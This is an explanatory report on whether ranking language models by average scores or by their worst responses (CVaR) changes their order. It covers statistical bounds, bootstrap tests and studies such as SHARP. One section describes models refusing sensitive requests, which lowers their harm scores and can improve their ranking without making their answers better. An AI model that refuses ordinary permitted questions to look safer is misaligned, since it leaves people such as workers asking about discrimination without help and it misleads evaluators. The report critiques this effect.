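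Reversals that depend on rare, severe failures take more data to show. Model A from the previous section scores 90 in 95% of cases and 20 in the rest. If a test finds a failure rate of $\hat f$, the estimated mean is $90 - 70\hat f$ and the estimated CVaR for the worst 10% is $90 - 700\hat f$, as long as $\hat f$ is below 10%. Any error in the failure rate therefore changes the CVaR estimate ten times as much as the mean, which is the largest ratio possible at that tail fraction.

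The number of cases needed also depends on the size of the gap between Model A and Model B, which always scores 80. The table shows roughly how many cases an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting each gap with a test at the standard 5% significance level.

| Criterion (higher is better) | Leader | Gap in points | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | A | 6.5 | 45 |
| CVaR, worst 30% | B | 1.7 | 7,300 |
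| CVaR, worst 20% | B | 7.5 | 810 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | B | 25 | 290 |

*These figures use a normal approximation, which is crude for the first row, where the test would contain only about two failures.*

Here the models are easier to compare on their worst 10% than on their worst 30%. The estimate for the worst 10% is noisier, but the gap between the models is much larger. Close to the crossover level of 35%, the gap approaches zero, and the evaluator would need an enormous test to detect it.

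All of this assumes that losses are not too extreme. In *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) study heavy-tailed losses, where the variance may be infinite. Their error bound grows in proportion to $1/p$ and can shrink very slowly as data accumulates. If only moments up to order 1.5 are finite, halving the bound takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four. They also construct a case in which one option truly has the lower CVaR, but changing a single observation can reverse the estimated order. The probability of drawing such a sample falls only slowly as the sample grows. Scores on a 0–100 scale cannot have such heavy tails, but repair bills and computing costs might.

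### Confidence bounds without a known distribution

*Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives bounds that do not require the evaluator to know the shape of the distribution. The paper works with losses, so the versions below are adapted to scores. They use $n$ independent cases, and the probability that a bound fails is at most $\delta$.

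For a quantile, define a margin

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If the scores have a continuous distribution, the true VaR at $p$ lies between the observed quantiles at $p - \varepsilon$ and $p + \varepsilon$. With 901 prompts and 95% confidence, the margin $\varepsilon$ is 4.5 percentage points, so the edge of the worst 5% lies between the 5th and the 86th lowest scores. This margin covers every quantile at once, so it is wider than necessary for someone who needs only one. A binomial calculation for the 5% quantile alone narrows the range to about the 32nd to the 59th lowest scores.

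Bounds on CVaR need to limit how bad the tail can be. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) makes the same contrast: its quantile bounds put no restriction on the tail, while its CVaR bounds assume that the tail is not heavy. Lindemann and colleagues assume that all scores lie in a range of width $R$. Using a theorem by Wang and Gao, and writing $\widehat{C}$ for the estimated CVaR, they get

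$$\widehat{C} - R\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{np}} \;\le\; \operatorname{CVaR}_p(X) \;\le\; \widehat{C} + R\sqrt{\frac{11\ln(3/\delta)}{np}}$$

The matching bounds for the mean are $R\,\varepsilon$ on either side. For 901 prompts scored from 0 to 100, the 95% bounds extend this far from the estimate:

| Criterion | Points below | Points above |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 21 | 32 |
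| CVaR, worst 20% | 34 | 50 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 67 | 100 |

The last row is nearly useless, because it spans most or all of the scale. The bounds widen because of the term $np$, the number of cases in the tail. The shortfall below VaR is at most $R$ and is above zero in at most a share $p$ of cases, so its variance is at most $pR^2$. Putting this into the formula for the standard error gives at most

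$$\frac{1}{p\sqrt{n}} \times R\sqrt{p} = \frac{R}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Moving from the worst 5% to the worst 1% therefore takes five times as many cases to keep the same width.

Lindemann and colleagues use a delivery robot to illustrate the difficulty. The robot has to visit two places while avoiding two regions whose positions are uncertain. They simulated 15,000 draws of those positions for each of six routes and measured how far each route was from failing. The table compares two of the better routes at 99% confidence. Lower numbers are better, and negative numbers mean the robot succeeded with a margin.

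| Criterion (lower is better) | Route 4 | Route 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.253 to −0.233 | −0.260 to −0.240 |
| VaR at 5% | −0.225 to −0.177 | −0.249 to −0.249 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −0.335 to −0.078 | −0.403 to −0.146 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −0.344 to 0.019 | −0.466 to −0.103 |
| CVaR, worst 2.5% | −0.384 to 0.130 | −0.556 to −0.042 |

Even with 750 draws in the worst 5%, CVaR does not separate the routes, although VaR does. The CVaR interval for Route 4 at that level is 18 times as wide as the interval for its mean. Part of that width arises because the formula is conservative, since some of the lower limits are below −0.25, the best possible result in this example. CVaR intervals are also wide for the driving controllers that the same researchers compared in the CARLA simulator.

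*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives a formula that can be tighter when even the bad losses are small, because it replaces the full range under the square root with the CVaR itself. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1 and the true CVaR for the worst 5% is 0.1. With 901 cases and 95% confidence, this bound limits the underestimate to about 0.27, compared with 0.67 for the formula above. But an evaluator does not know the true CVaR, so applying the bound takes further work.

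*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) describes a method that bounds CVaR by computing it for a slightly worse distribution than the one observed. With 901 cases and 95% confidence, this amounts to giving about 4.1% of all cases the worst possible score. The bound is still usable for the worst 20% of cases, where these make up about a fifth, but much less usable for the worst 5%, where they make up about four fifths.

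### The scenario bound

An evaluator who only needs an upper limit on VaR can use a much simpler method. Run the system $n$ times independently and record the largest loss. Each run has a probability of $1 - p$ of missing the worst share $p$ of outcomes, so all of them miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest observed loss is therefore at least as high as the VaR at $p$ with confidence of at least

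$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For the worst 1% and 95% confidence, $0.99^n$ has to be at most 0.05. This gives $n \ge \ln 0.05 / \ln 0.99 = 298.1$, or 299 runs.

| Tail fraction | Runs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Akella and colleagues include this approach among methods for verifying robots whose outcome distribution is unknown. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (2022) reports tests of it on several known distributions with 5,000 samples per trial, and the bound held in all 360 trials. These trials were an easy test for tail fractions of 1% or more, because 5,000 samples almost always include at least one from a tail of that size.

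The scenario bound cannot rank two controllers by itself. If the largest observed loss is 30 for one controller and 40 for the other, these are only upper limits on VaR, and the second controller may still have the lower VaR. The bound also does not limit how bad the losses above it are, but it can be used to limit CVaR if the worst possible loss is known. After 299 runs, the evaluator has 95% confidence that at most 1% of outcomes are worse than the largest observed loss. Those outcomes make up at most a fifth of the worst 5%. If the largest observed loss is 30 and the maximum possible loss is 100, the CVaR for the worst 5% is at most 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 44.

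### Reversals caused by noise

Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, use the term "rank reversal" for a different problem. They take one performance measure $\varphi$ and ask how often its estimate $\hat\varphi$ puts two models in the wrong order:

$$\Pr\big(\operatorname{rank}\{\hat\varphi(A), \hat\varphi(B)\} \ne \operatorname{rank}\{\varphi(A), \varphi(B)\}\big)$$

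The mean and CVaR measure different things, so a reversal between them can be real. But two criteria can also appear to rank models differently when they do not, because of a reversal in Binette and Reiter's sense, which is always an error.

One of their examples uses census data on 20,640 Californian neighbourhoods. They drew samples of 2,000, trained a linear model and a decision tree to predict house prices, and compared the two by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on data left out of its training. The decision tree was much better, with a typical error of about $74,000 against $200,000 for the linear model. The cross-validation estimates were almost exactly right on average. Yet the procedure picked the linear model in 75.3% of 50,000 repetitions.

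A handful of unusual neighbourhoods caused this. The linear model predicted prices of minus several million dollars for some of them, so it looked terrible in the few samples that contained them and good in the rest. A sample of this size has about a 75% chance of including none of three given neighbourhoods. The criterion here was an ordinary mean, so rare, extreme errors can ruin estimates of the average too.

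Noise can also create apparent reversals between two equally good models. Suppose their scores are independent and have the same normal distribution, so neither is better on any criterion. In a large test, the estimated gaps in the mean and in the CVaR for the worst 5% have a correlation of 1/2.47, or about 0.41. The two gaps have opposite signs with probability $\arccos(0.41)/\pi$, which is about 37%. A larger test shrinks both gaps but does not make opposite signs less frequent. Ten such models form 45 pairs, of which about 16 or 17 would appear to reverse.

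### Testing for a reversal

The bootstrap is a practical way to measure this noise. It treats the test cases as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from them. For a claim that Model A is better on average and Model B is better in the tail, the procedure is:

1. Choose the score, the tail fraction and the smallest gap worth reporting before looking at the results.
2. Run both models on the same cases.
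3. Draw $n$ cases at random with replacement, keeping both models' scores for each case together. Calculate the gap in the mean and the gap in CVaR.
4. Repeat this about 10,000 times, and take the middle 95% of each set of gaps as its interval.
5. Report a reversal only if the interval for the mean gap lies entirely on A's side of zero and the interval for the CVaR gap lies entirely on B's side.

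Pairing the two models' scores on each case removes noise from some cases being harder for both models. If the scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, pairing cuts the variance of the gap between their means by 80%. Pairing may help much less in the tail, where the models can fail on different cases.

The evaluator should resample whatever unit the tail is defined over. For a tail over prompts, that means resampling whole prompts, each with all its repeated answers. Treating 20 answers to one prompt as 20 independent cases would make the confidence intervals too narrow. For a tail over training seeds, the evaluator should resample training runs.

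Testing many pairs requires stricter intervals. Four models make six pairs, so a simple correction divides the 5% error rate by six and uses 99.2% intervals instead of 95%. An evaluator who also tries five tail fractions makes 30 comparisons and would divide by 30. Requiring both gaps to pass needs no further correction, because if there is no reversal, at least one gap is zero or in the wrong direction, and the test of that gap already limits the chance of a false claim.

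Held-out confirmation is a good alternative when nobody knows in advance which pair of models or tail fraction to examine. The evaluator searches for reversals in one half of the cases, then tests the most promising one in the other half without changing any of the settings. Splitting the cases leaves fewer in the tail, so with 901 prompts, the worst 5% of each half contains only about 22.

Bootstrap intervals are usually narrower than the distribution-free bounds, but they are approximate and can't account for failures that didn't appear in the test. If a Californian sample had contained none of the unusual neighbourhoods, resampling it would have made the linear model's lead look secure. Evaluators can also remove each model's worst result and check whether the ranking changes, as the fragile case constructed by Mulumudi and colleagues suggests. If the ranking depends on one prompt, the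 evaluator should collect more prompts like it.

A small test produces wide intervals, so an interval that includes zero does not prove that two models are equal. To show that they are practically tied, the evaluator should set a tolerance in advance and check that the whole interval falls inside it.

### A tail difference that disappeared with more data

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, applied rules of this kind to language models. Zhou asked whether the tail index, which describes the shape of a distribution's tail, could distinguish models that matched on the mean and CVaR. A positive index means that the probability of more extreme results falls slowly, zero means that it falls exponentially, and a negative index means that results cannot go beyond a limit.

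The test used four open-weight models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters. Each wrote one continuation for each of 30,000 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, and a classifier called Detoxify scored the continuations for toxicity. Zhou fixed five conditions, or gates, before the main runs:

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equal means | The 95% interval for the gap lies within ±0.10 |
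| Equal CVaR, worst 10% | The 95% interval for the gap lies within ±0.20 |
| Sample size | At least 500 results beyond the tail threshold for each model |
| Goodness of fit | The standard tail model fits the data |
| Stability | The index changes by less than 0.05 at nearby thresholds |

*The tolerances are in log-odds units.*

A pair that passed all five gates also needed non-overlapping intervals for the tail index and a gap of more than 0.10 between the two models' indices. When the index is near zero, a standard test needs about $15.7/\Delta^2$ results beyond the threshold for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $\Delta$. Detecting a gap of 0.10 therefore takes about 1,570 such results per model, or 31,400 prompts if the threshold marks the worst 5% of results. With the same threshold, detecting a gap of 0.05 takes about 125,600 prompts per model.

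In a pilot, Zhou ran Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 prompts with and without random noise in its inputs. The estimated tail index was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, a gap of 0.28, and the tail model fitted well in both conditions. But only 100 results in each condition were beyond the threshold, so the comparison failed the sample-size gate. At 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a gap of 0.009.

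The larger runs produced two more false leads. Detoxify's scores cannot exceed 1, and many of Mistral-Nemo's worst results clustered just below that limit. This distorted the tail index until Zhou converted the scores to log-odds. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B then appeared to differ by 0.139, with non-overlapping intervals, when the threshold marked the worst 3%. The difference did not pass at any of the four other thresholds, and it failed the stability gate.

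None of the six pairs passed. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B matched on both the mean and CVaR, and their tail indices differed by 0.095 with overlapping intervals. This is weak evidence that tail shape never matters, because the result depends on one pair and the rules would detect a true gap of exactly 0.10 only about 46% of the time. Zhou also switched to log-odds and chose the final threshold after seeing the data, although no pair passed at any of the five thresholds. A second scoring method did not support the claim either, because the tail model did not fit its scores at all.

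Zhou's result does not refute rankings based on CVaR, which measures the average severity of the tail, not its shape. Zhou considers the CVaR-based approach of Nitsure and colleagues the appropriate choice for these data. The study also shows that estimating CVaR precisely takes a lot of data. Two other pairs of models matched on the mean and had similar CVaRs, but their CVaR intervals were too wide to pass the second gate, even with 3,000 prompts in each model's worst 10%.

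The ceiling on Detoxify's scores is also a problem for CVaR. The classifier gave nearly identical scores to a fictional threat, a sports rant and a quoted argument, so an average of such scores may not reflect differences in severity. Converting the scores to log-odds spreads them out but can change which model has the better mean or CVaR. It cannot change a VaR ranking, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

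### Estimating rare behaviour in language models

Even 30,000 prompts are too few for behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 answers. Direct sampling is imprecise even for much more common behaviour. Ten occurrences in 10,000 answers give a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Two papers from 2026 adapt methods from engineering and statistics that were developed for rare events.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from a modified copy of the model that shows the behaviour more often, then weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities of answer $x$ under the original and the copy, and $h(x)$ is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

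$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 answers from the original and once in 10 from the copy. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 50 show it. If their weights average 0.001, the estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. A direct sample of 500 answers from the original would probably include no examples. If the copy differs too much from the original, a few answers with huge weights will dominate the estimate.

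In tests, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and about 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internal parameters, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial systems. It relies on an automated judge that can make mistakes. The tests covered only single exchanges with models that do not write out their reasoning first. Small changes in wording sometimes changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt may be inaccurate for similar prompts.

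Angell and colleagues also report a change in ranking, based on direct sampling. They gave five models 313 harmful requests and counted the requests that drew at least one harmful answer. They report that Llama-3.1-8B did better than Qwen2.5-7B at first but worse after 1,000 answers per request. But when each model gave only its most likely answer, the two tied at 1.6% of requests. After 10,000 answers per request, the figures were 74.0% for Llama and 63.9% for Qwen. This final gap is about 2.7 standard errors if the two sets of results are treated as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that Llama was ahead earlier is much weaker, so repeated sampling may have broken a tie instead of reversing the ranking.

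*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* uses sequential Monte Carlo, which estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. The program starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 10% that produce the most extreme responses. It then generates variations of those prompts, accepts only those whose responses stay beyond the current threshold, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. Each completed stage multiplies the estimate by 0.1. If two stages are complete and 33.1% of the current prompts reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331, or about 0.33%.

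This method needs only the model's responses. The researchers applied it to ten open-weight and two commercial models, looking for extremely long responses and, in the open-weight models, extremely repetitive ones. Each estimate took between 200 and 3,700 evaluations. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, 3,700 evaluations gave a 0.03% probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The same number of direct samples would contain about one such response.

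The ranking of GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron-Nano-9B may reverse between typical and extreme response length. On a shared set of random prompts, GPT-OSS-20B had a shorter median response (329 tokens versus 386) but a higher estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens (1.8% versus 0.9%). The difference in medians is large relative to its likely error. The tail probabilities correspond to about 18 and 9 responses per thousand prompts, a difference that chance could plausibly produce.

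In another comparison, the models kept the same order under both prompt distributions the researchers tried. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning was less likely than Qwen3.8-27B to produce extremely long responses and more likely to produce extremely repetitive ones. The estimates still changed a great deal, and Qwen3.8-27B's estimated probability of extreme repetition was 5.0% under one distribution and 0.09% under the other.

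The prompts in these tests are strings of tokens that a mathematical procedure selects, so the probabilities are not estimates of what ordinary users would see. The researchers checked four configurations against direct sampling and the results agreed well, but they do not claim the same accuracy for much rarer events. Tied scores, as when several responses have the same length, can also bias the results.

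Both methods estimate how often a behaviour crosses a fixed line. To calculate CVaR, an evaluator also needs to know how far beyond the line the results go. For a loss $L$, the probabilities at a series of higher thresholds supply this information, because

$$\operatorname{E}[\max(L - s,\,0)] = \int_s^\infty \Pr(L > t)\,dt$$

With $s$ set to the VaR, Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula turns this average excess into CVaR.

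## Language models re-ranked by their worst responses

Several studies scored every response from a set of language models, ranked the models by their typical results, and then ranked them again with more weight on the worst responses. Most pairs of models kept their order. When the order changed, the evaluator's attitude to risk was often not the main cause.

### Win rates and dominance tests

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues built the first detailed framework of this kind in *Risk Assessment and Statistical Significance in the Age of Foundation Models* (2023) and expanded it in their 2024 paper on risk-aware benchmarking. Earlier researchers had compared language models by first-order dominance. The new framework added second-order dominance, which reflects the preferences of risk-averse evaluators.

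Their main test used 5,000 instructions and the answers of 12 open language models. Eight automatic metrics compared each answer with a reference answer. The researchers replaced each value with its percentile among all the models' answers, then took a weighted geometric mean of the eight percentiles. This gives uneven answers a lower score than an ordinary average would. With equal weights, an answer at the 90th percentile on seven metrics and the 1st on the eighth gets 0.51 instead of 0.79. But percentiles don't measure the size of the gaps between answers, so the worst answer in the pool gets the same percentile whether it is slightly or vastly worse than the next.

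Exact dominance is rare in real data, so the framework measures how close each model comes to it. The violation ratio of model $X$ over model $Y$ is

$$\varepsilon(X, Y) = \frac{\int_0^1 \max\big(Q_Y(p) - Q_X(p),\, 0\big)^2\,dp}{\int_0^1 \big(Q_X(p) - Q_Y(p)\big)^2\,dp}$$

For first-order dominance, $Q(p)$ is the quantile at $p$. For second-order dominance, it is the integrated quantile, which equals $p$ times the CVaR at $p$. The ratio is 0 if $X$ dominates $Y$ and 1 if $Y$ dominates $X$. The researchers average each model's ratios against all the other models and use a bootstrap to test whether one model's average is lower than another's. They then use a Borda count to rank the models by how many of these pairwise tests they win.

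Nitsure and colleagues compared the results with rankings by mean win rate. HELM (a language-model benchmark from Stanford University) and other leaderboards ranked models this way at the time. Nitsure and colleagues define one version as the share of rival models with a lower average score, and another as the share of test cases on which a model does at least as well as every rival. The second version ignores the size of losses. If a model beats its only rival by 1 point on nine prompts and loses by 80 points on the tenth, its win rate is 90%, even though its mean score is 7.1 points lower.

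Flan-T5, a model from Google, had the most striking change in rank:

| What the researchers ranked | Mean win rate | First-order test | Second-order test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged score | 6th | 11th | 12th |
| Each metric separately, then combined | 5th | 8th | 12th |
| ChatGPT's judgments of the answers | not given | 12th | 11th |

*1st is best and 12th is worst.*

On the merged score, Flan-T5 had already dropped to 11th under the first-order test, which gives gaps among good answers the same weight as gaps among bad ones. Most of its drop therefore came from measuring the size of gaps instead of counting wins. Risk aversion may have mattered more when the researchers ranked the models on each metric separately, since Flan-T5 then dropped another four places between the first- and second-order tests.

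These results compare rankings by dominance with rankings by win rate. The paper gives no separate ranking by the plain mean. One version of win rate is based on averages, and on a single score it would put the models in the same order as the mean. The paper does not specify which version it used, so Flan-T5's drop does not establish a reversal between ranking by the mean and ranking by the worst responses.

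The second-order test is also less cautious than it sounds. Take Model A from the earlier sections, which scores 90 in 95% of cases and 20 in the rest, and Model B, which always scores 80. A's first-order violation ratio over B is 0.65, so the first-order test favours B. Its second-order ratio is only 0.10, so the second-order test favours A, even though B has the higher CVaR at every tail fraction below 35%. The second-order test multiplies CVaR by $p$, so a gap in the worst 5% gets very little weight compared with a gap over the whole distribution. The first-order test squares A's rare 60-point shortfalls, so they count heavily. A change in ranking between the two tests is therefore a poor measure of how much risk aversion matters.

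Across all 12 models, switching the merged score from win rate to the first-order test reverses the order of 11 of the 66 pairs. Switching from the first-order to the second-order test reverses four pairs, including Alpaca and ChatGLM, which swap second and third place. OpenAssistant comes first in every ranking.

As a check, Nitsure and colleagues ranked the models by ChatGPT's comparisons of their answers and found that the second-order ranking agreed with this better than win rate did. In the published ranks, the second-order ranking puts 57 of the 66 pairs of models in the same order as the second-order ranking of ChatGPT's judgments, while win rate matches on 50. The first-order ranking also matches on 57, so this check supports measuring the size of gaps but gives no reason to prefer the risk-averse second-order test to the first-order one.

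### Toxicity rankings that stayed the same

Nitsure and colleagues also ranked five models by the toxicity of their writing: three sizes of Llama 2, MPT-30B and Falcon-40B. Each model wrote ten continuations for each of about 20,000 prompts, roughly half of them toxic. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, scored the text on six measures, including insults and threats.

The researchers ranked the models on toxic prompts, non-toxic prompts and both together. They scored the continuations with and without the prompts, and combined the six measures in two ways. This gave 12 comparisons between first- and second-order rankings. The two rankings were identical in nine of them, including all four that used both kinds of prompt.

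In two of the three exceptions, only one pair of models reversed. In the third, four of the ten pairs reversed, and MPT-30B fell from first to fourth. That comparison used non-toxic prompts, scored the prompt and continuation together, and combined separate rankings for the six measures. When the researchers instead merged the measures into one score for the same text, MPT-30B came third under both tests, so its fall depended on how they combined the measures.

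The choice of text to score made a larger and more consistent difference. On toxic prompts, the second-order test ranked MPT-30B first and the largest Llama 2 fourth when the classifier scored only the continuation. When it scored the prompt and continuation together, Llama 2 ranked first and MPT-30B fourth. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to judge a model's output in the context of the prompt before deciding how much weight to give its worst outputs.

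These data also contain a real example of the problem with subtracting the standard deviation. When models were scored on attacks on people's identity in response to non-toxic prompts, that rule put the smallest Llama 2 ahead of MPT-30B, but second-order dominance and a rule based on CVaR put MPT-30B first. Nitsure and colleagues attribute such conflicts to distributions with a long tail of bad results.

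### One swap in 55 pairs

The clearest direct comparison of mean and CVaR comes from *SHARP*, published in January 2026. It tested 11 models on the same 901 socially sensitive prompts, many designed to expose bias. Three other language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability without being told which model had written it.

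For each kind of harm, the researchers combined the three judges' scores with a formula that leans towards the harshest one. If two judges give 0 and the third gives 1, the result is 0.78, not the average of 0.33. The four combined scores $h_i$, each between 0 and 1, then produce a total harm score $H$ and a log-risk $L$:

$$H = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{4}(1 - h_i), \qquad L \approx -\ln(1 - H)$$

A response that scores 0.2 for every kind of harm has a total harm score of 0.59 and a log-risk of 0.89. The logarithm spreads out scores near 1, so total harm scores of 0.99 and 0.999 become log-risks of 4.6 and 6.9.

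| Model | Mean log-risk | Rank by mean | CVaR, worst 5% | Rank by CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1 | 1.689 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 2 | 3.782 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3 | 3.499 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 4 | 3.868 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.589 | 5 | 3.895 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 6 | 4.519 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.209 | 7 | 5.286 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 8 | 5.735 | 8 |
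| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 9 | 5.988 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 10 | 7.934 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 11 | 8.397 | 11 |

*Lower log-risk is better.*

Eleven models form 55 pairs, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places. Claude has the lower mean and Gemini has the lower CVaR, but the 95% bootstrap intervals overlap on both:

| Criterion (lower is better) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
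|---|---|---|
| Mean log-risk | 0.387 to 0.516 | 0.402 to 0.524 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 3.30 to 4.25 | 3.15 to 3.83 |

Pairing the two models' results by prompt might still separate them, but their means differ by only 0.014. Pairing would make that gap statistically significant only if the two models' log-risks had a correlation of about 0.98 across prompts. That is implausible, since differences between prompts explain only 26% of the variation in the whole dataset. The evidence therefore fits a tie on the mean better than a real reversal, though the models may differ in the tail.

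The researchers describe another pair, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-Chat, as a "decision flip", but their table ranks these models seventh and eighth on both criteria. The 95% interval for the gap in CVaR runs from −0.23 to 1.25, so the data do not clearly separate their tails either.

A few more pairs of models swap places when each kind of harm is ranked separately. In the table below, the first model in each pair has the better mean and the second has the better CVaR for the worst 5%.

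| Kind of harm | Pairs that swap, out of 55 |
|---|---|
| Bias | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B; Mistral Large and DeepSeek-Chat |
| Unfairness | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro; Mistral Large and DeepSeek-Chat |
| Ethical problems | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B; GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-Chat |
| Factual unreliability | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro; Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B |

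*Lower harm scores are better.*

Two models swap places in ten of the 220 comparisons, and in each of those ten their means differ by less than 13%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap on three of the four kinds of harm, which hints at a real difference between their tails. But these three swaps are not independent evidence, because the same judges scored the same responses for all four kinds of harm.

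*SHARP* also ranks the models on each prompt and averages those ranks, which gives the same order as win rates averaged over prompts and rivals. Switching from the mean to average rank reverses three pairs of models, compared with one for CVaR.

### Do tails separate models more than averages?

*SHARP* argues that the models differ much more in their worst responses than on average. This is true of absolute differences in log-risk, where the gap between the best and worst models is 6.7 for CVaR and 2.0 for the mean. But the relative difference is larger for the mean. The worst model's mean is almost 14 times the best model's, while its CVaR is about 5 times the best model's.

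Claude Sonnet 4.5 does far better than the rest, but leaving it out doesn't change the conclusion. Without it, the highest CVaR is 2.4 times the lowest, and the highest mean is 4.8 times the lowest.

Even the absolute comparison depends on taking the logarithm. On the original scale from 0 to 1, the mean harm score ranges from 0.101 to 0.612, while CVaR ranges only from 0.772 to 0.998. Most models have a few responses near the top of that scale, so their tails look almost the same. The researchers chose log-risk partly to avoid this crowding. They describe it as useful mainly for ordering responses, so the size of the gaps between log-risk values may not mean much.

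Counting the pairs whose intervals don't overlap avoids the problem of scale. By this count, the mean separates 44 of the 55 pairs and CVaR separates 41. The paper's own test, which bootstraps the gaps in CVaR, also separates 44.

The paper's abstract also mentions models with similar average risk but "more than twofold differences in tail exposure". No pair in the main results fits that description. Whenever one model's CVaR is more than twice another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times the other's.

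The results still support the researchers' more modest recommendation to sort models into risk tiers, or exclude those above a chosen CVaR limit, instead of relying on a strict ranking, though tiers based on the mean would be much the same here.

### Judges that also take the test

*SHARP* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both as judges and as tested models. The three companies that made the judges also made six of the 11 tested models, which took six of the top seven places. Those six may really be less harmful, but they may also have an advantage because models from the same company can have similar standards for a harmless answer. Hiding which model wrote each answer does not remove that advantage.

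The researchers tested each judge's influence by removing one judge at a time. Removing GPT-5.1 left the CVaR ranking unchanged, but removing either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered the rank correlation with the full panel to 0.891, which corresponds to three reversed pairs. Either of those removals changed the ranking more than switching from the mean to CVaR did. The researchers did not try a panel with no connection to the tested models.

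Changing the tail fraction from 5% to 10% or 2.5% reversed one pair each time. Moderate changes to the formula that combines the judges' scores reversed none.

Other safety rankings also depend on how researchers measure harm. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares 13 models by their rate of unsafe responses under different benchmarks and scoring rules. The ranks of the top and bottom models were fairly stable, but those of seven models nearer the middle had standard deviations of 1.30 to 2.57 places. In *SHARP*, switching to CVaR moved two models by one place each.

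### When refusing looks like safety

A model that refused every sensitive request would probably rank first in *SHARP* on both the mean and CVaR. *SHARP* acknowledges that refusals and evasive answers can lower measured harm, and it does not measure whether responses are useful. A low harm score may therefore mean that a model handled a difficult question well or that it did not answer.

Refusals can affect the tail more than the mean. Suppose a model has a log-risk of 6 on the worst 5% of prompts and 0.2 on the rest. If it starts refusing half of those worst prompts, and a refusal has a log-risk of 0, the results are:

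| Criterion (lower is better) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-risk | 0.49 | 0.34 | −31% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 6.0 | 3.1 | −48% |

This could reverse the ranking of two models even if their actual answers are equally harmful. For some requests, such as asking for instructions for hurting someone, refusing is the right response and the lower score is deserved. For a question about discrimination at work, a refusal may leave the person without help. Evaluators can tell these cases apart by reporting refusal rates separately and scoring the same responses for usefulness.

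Filters outside the model can have a similar effect. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the randomly generated prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If no blocked prompt could produce an extremely long response, the probability of such a response at the model's high reasoning setting rises from the estimated 0.03% to about 0.12% among the prompts that got through. Both figures are below the 1.3% estimate for GPT-5.4 at its own highest tested setting, so the filter does not explain the order of these two models, though it could easily change the order of models with closer estimates.

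A crude measure of harm can also penalise a model for giving good advice. *Beyond Accuracy* (Doshi, 2026) scored medical answers by searching for risky language, including instructions to stop a medicine or go to an emergency room. The largest of three Flan-T5 models used urgent language in 33.5% of its answers, compared with 0.5% for the smallest. But one test question came from a patient who had had chest tightness and shortness of breath for hours, and urgent advice may be correct in that case. Doshi does not claim to measure medical correctness. The study reports differences in the tails but does not list the mean and CVaR for each model, so readers cannot count the reversals.

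### Newer models and agents

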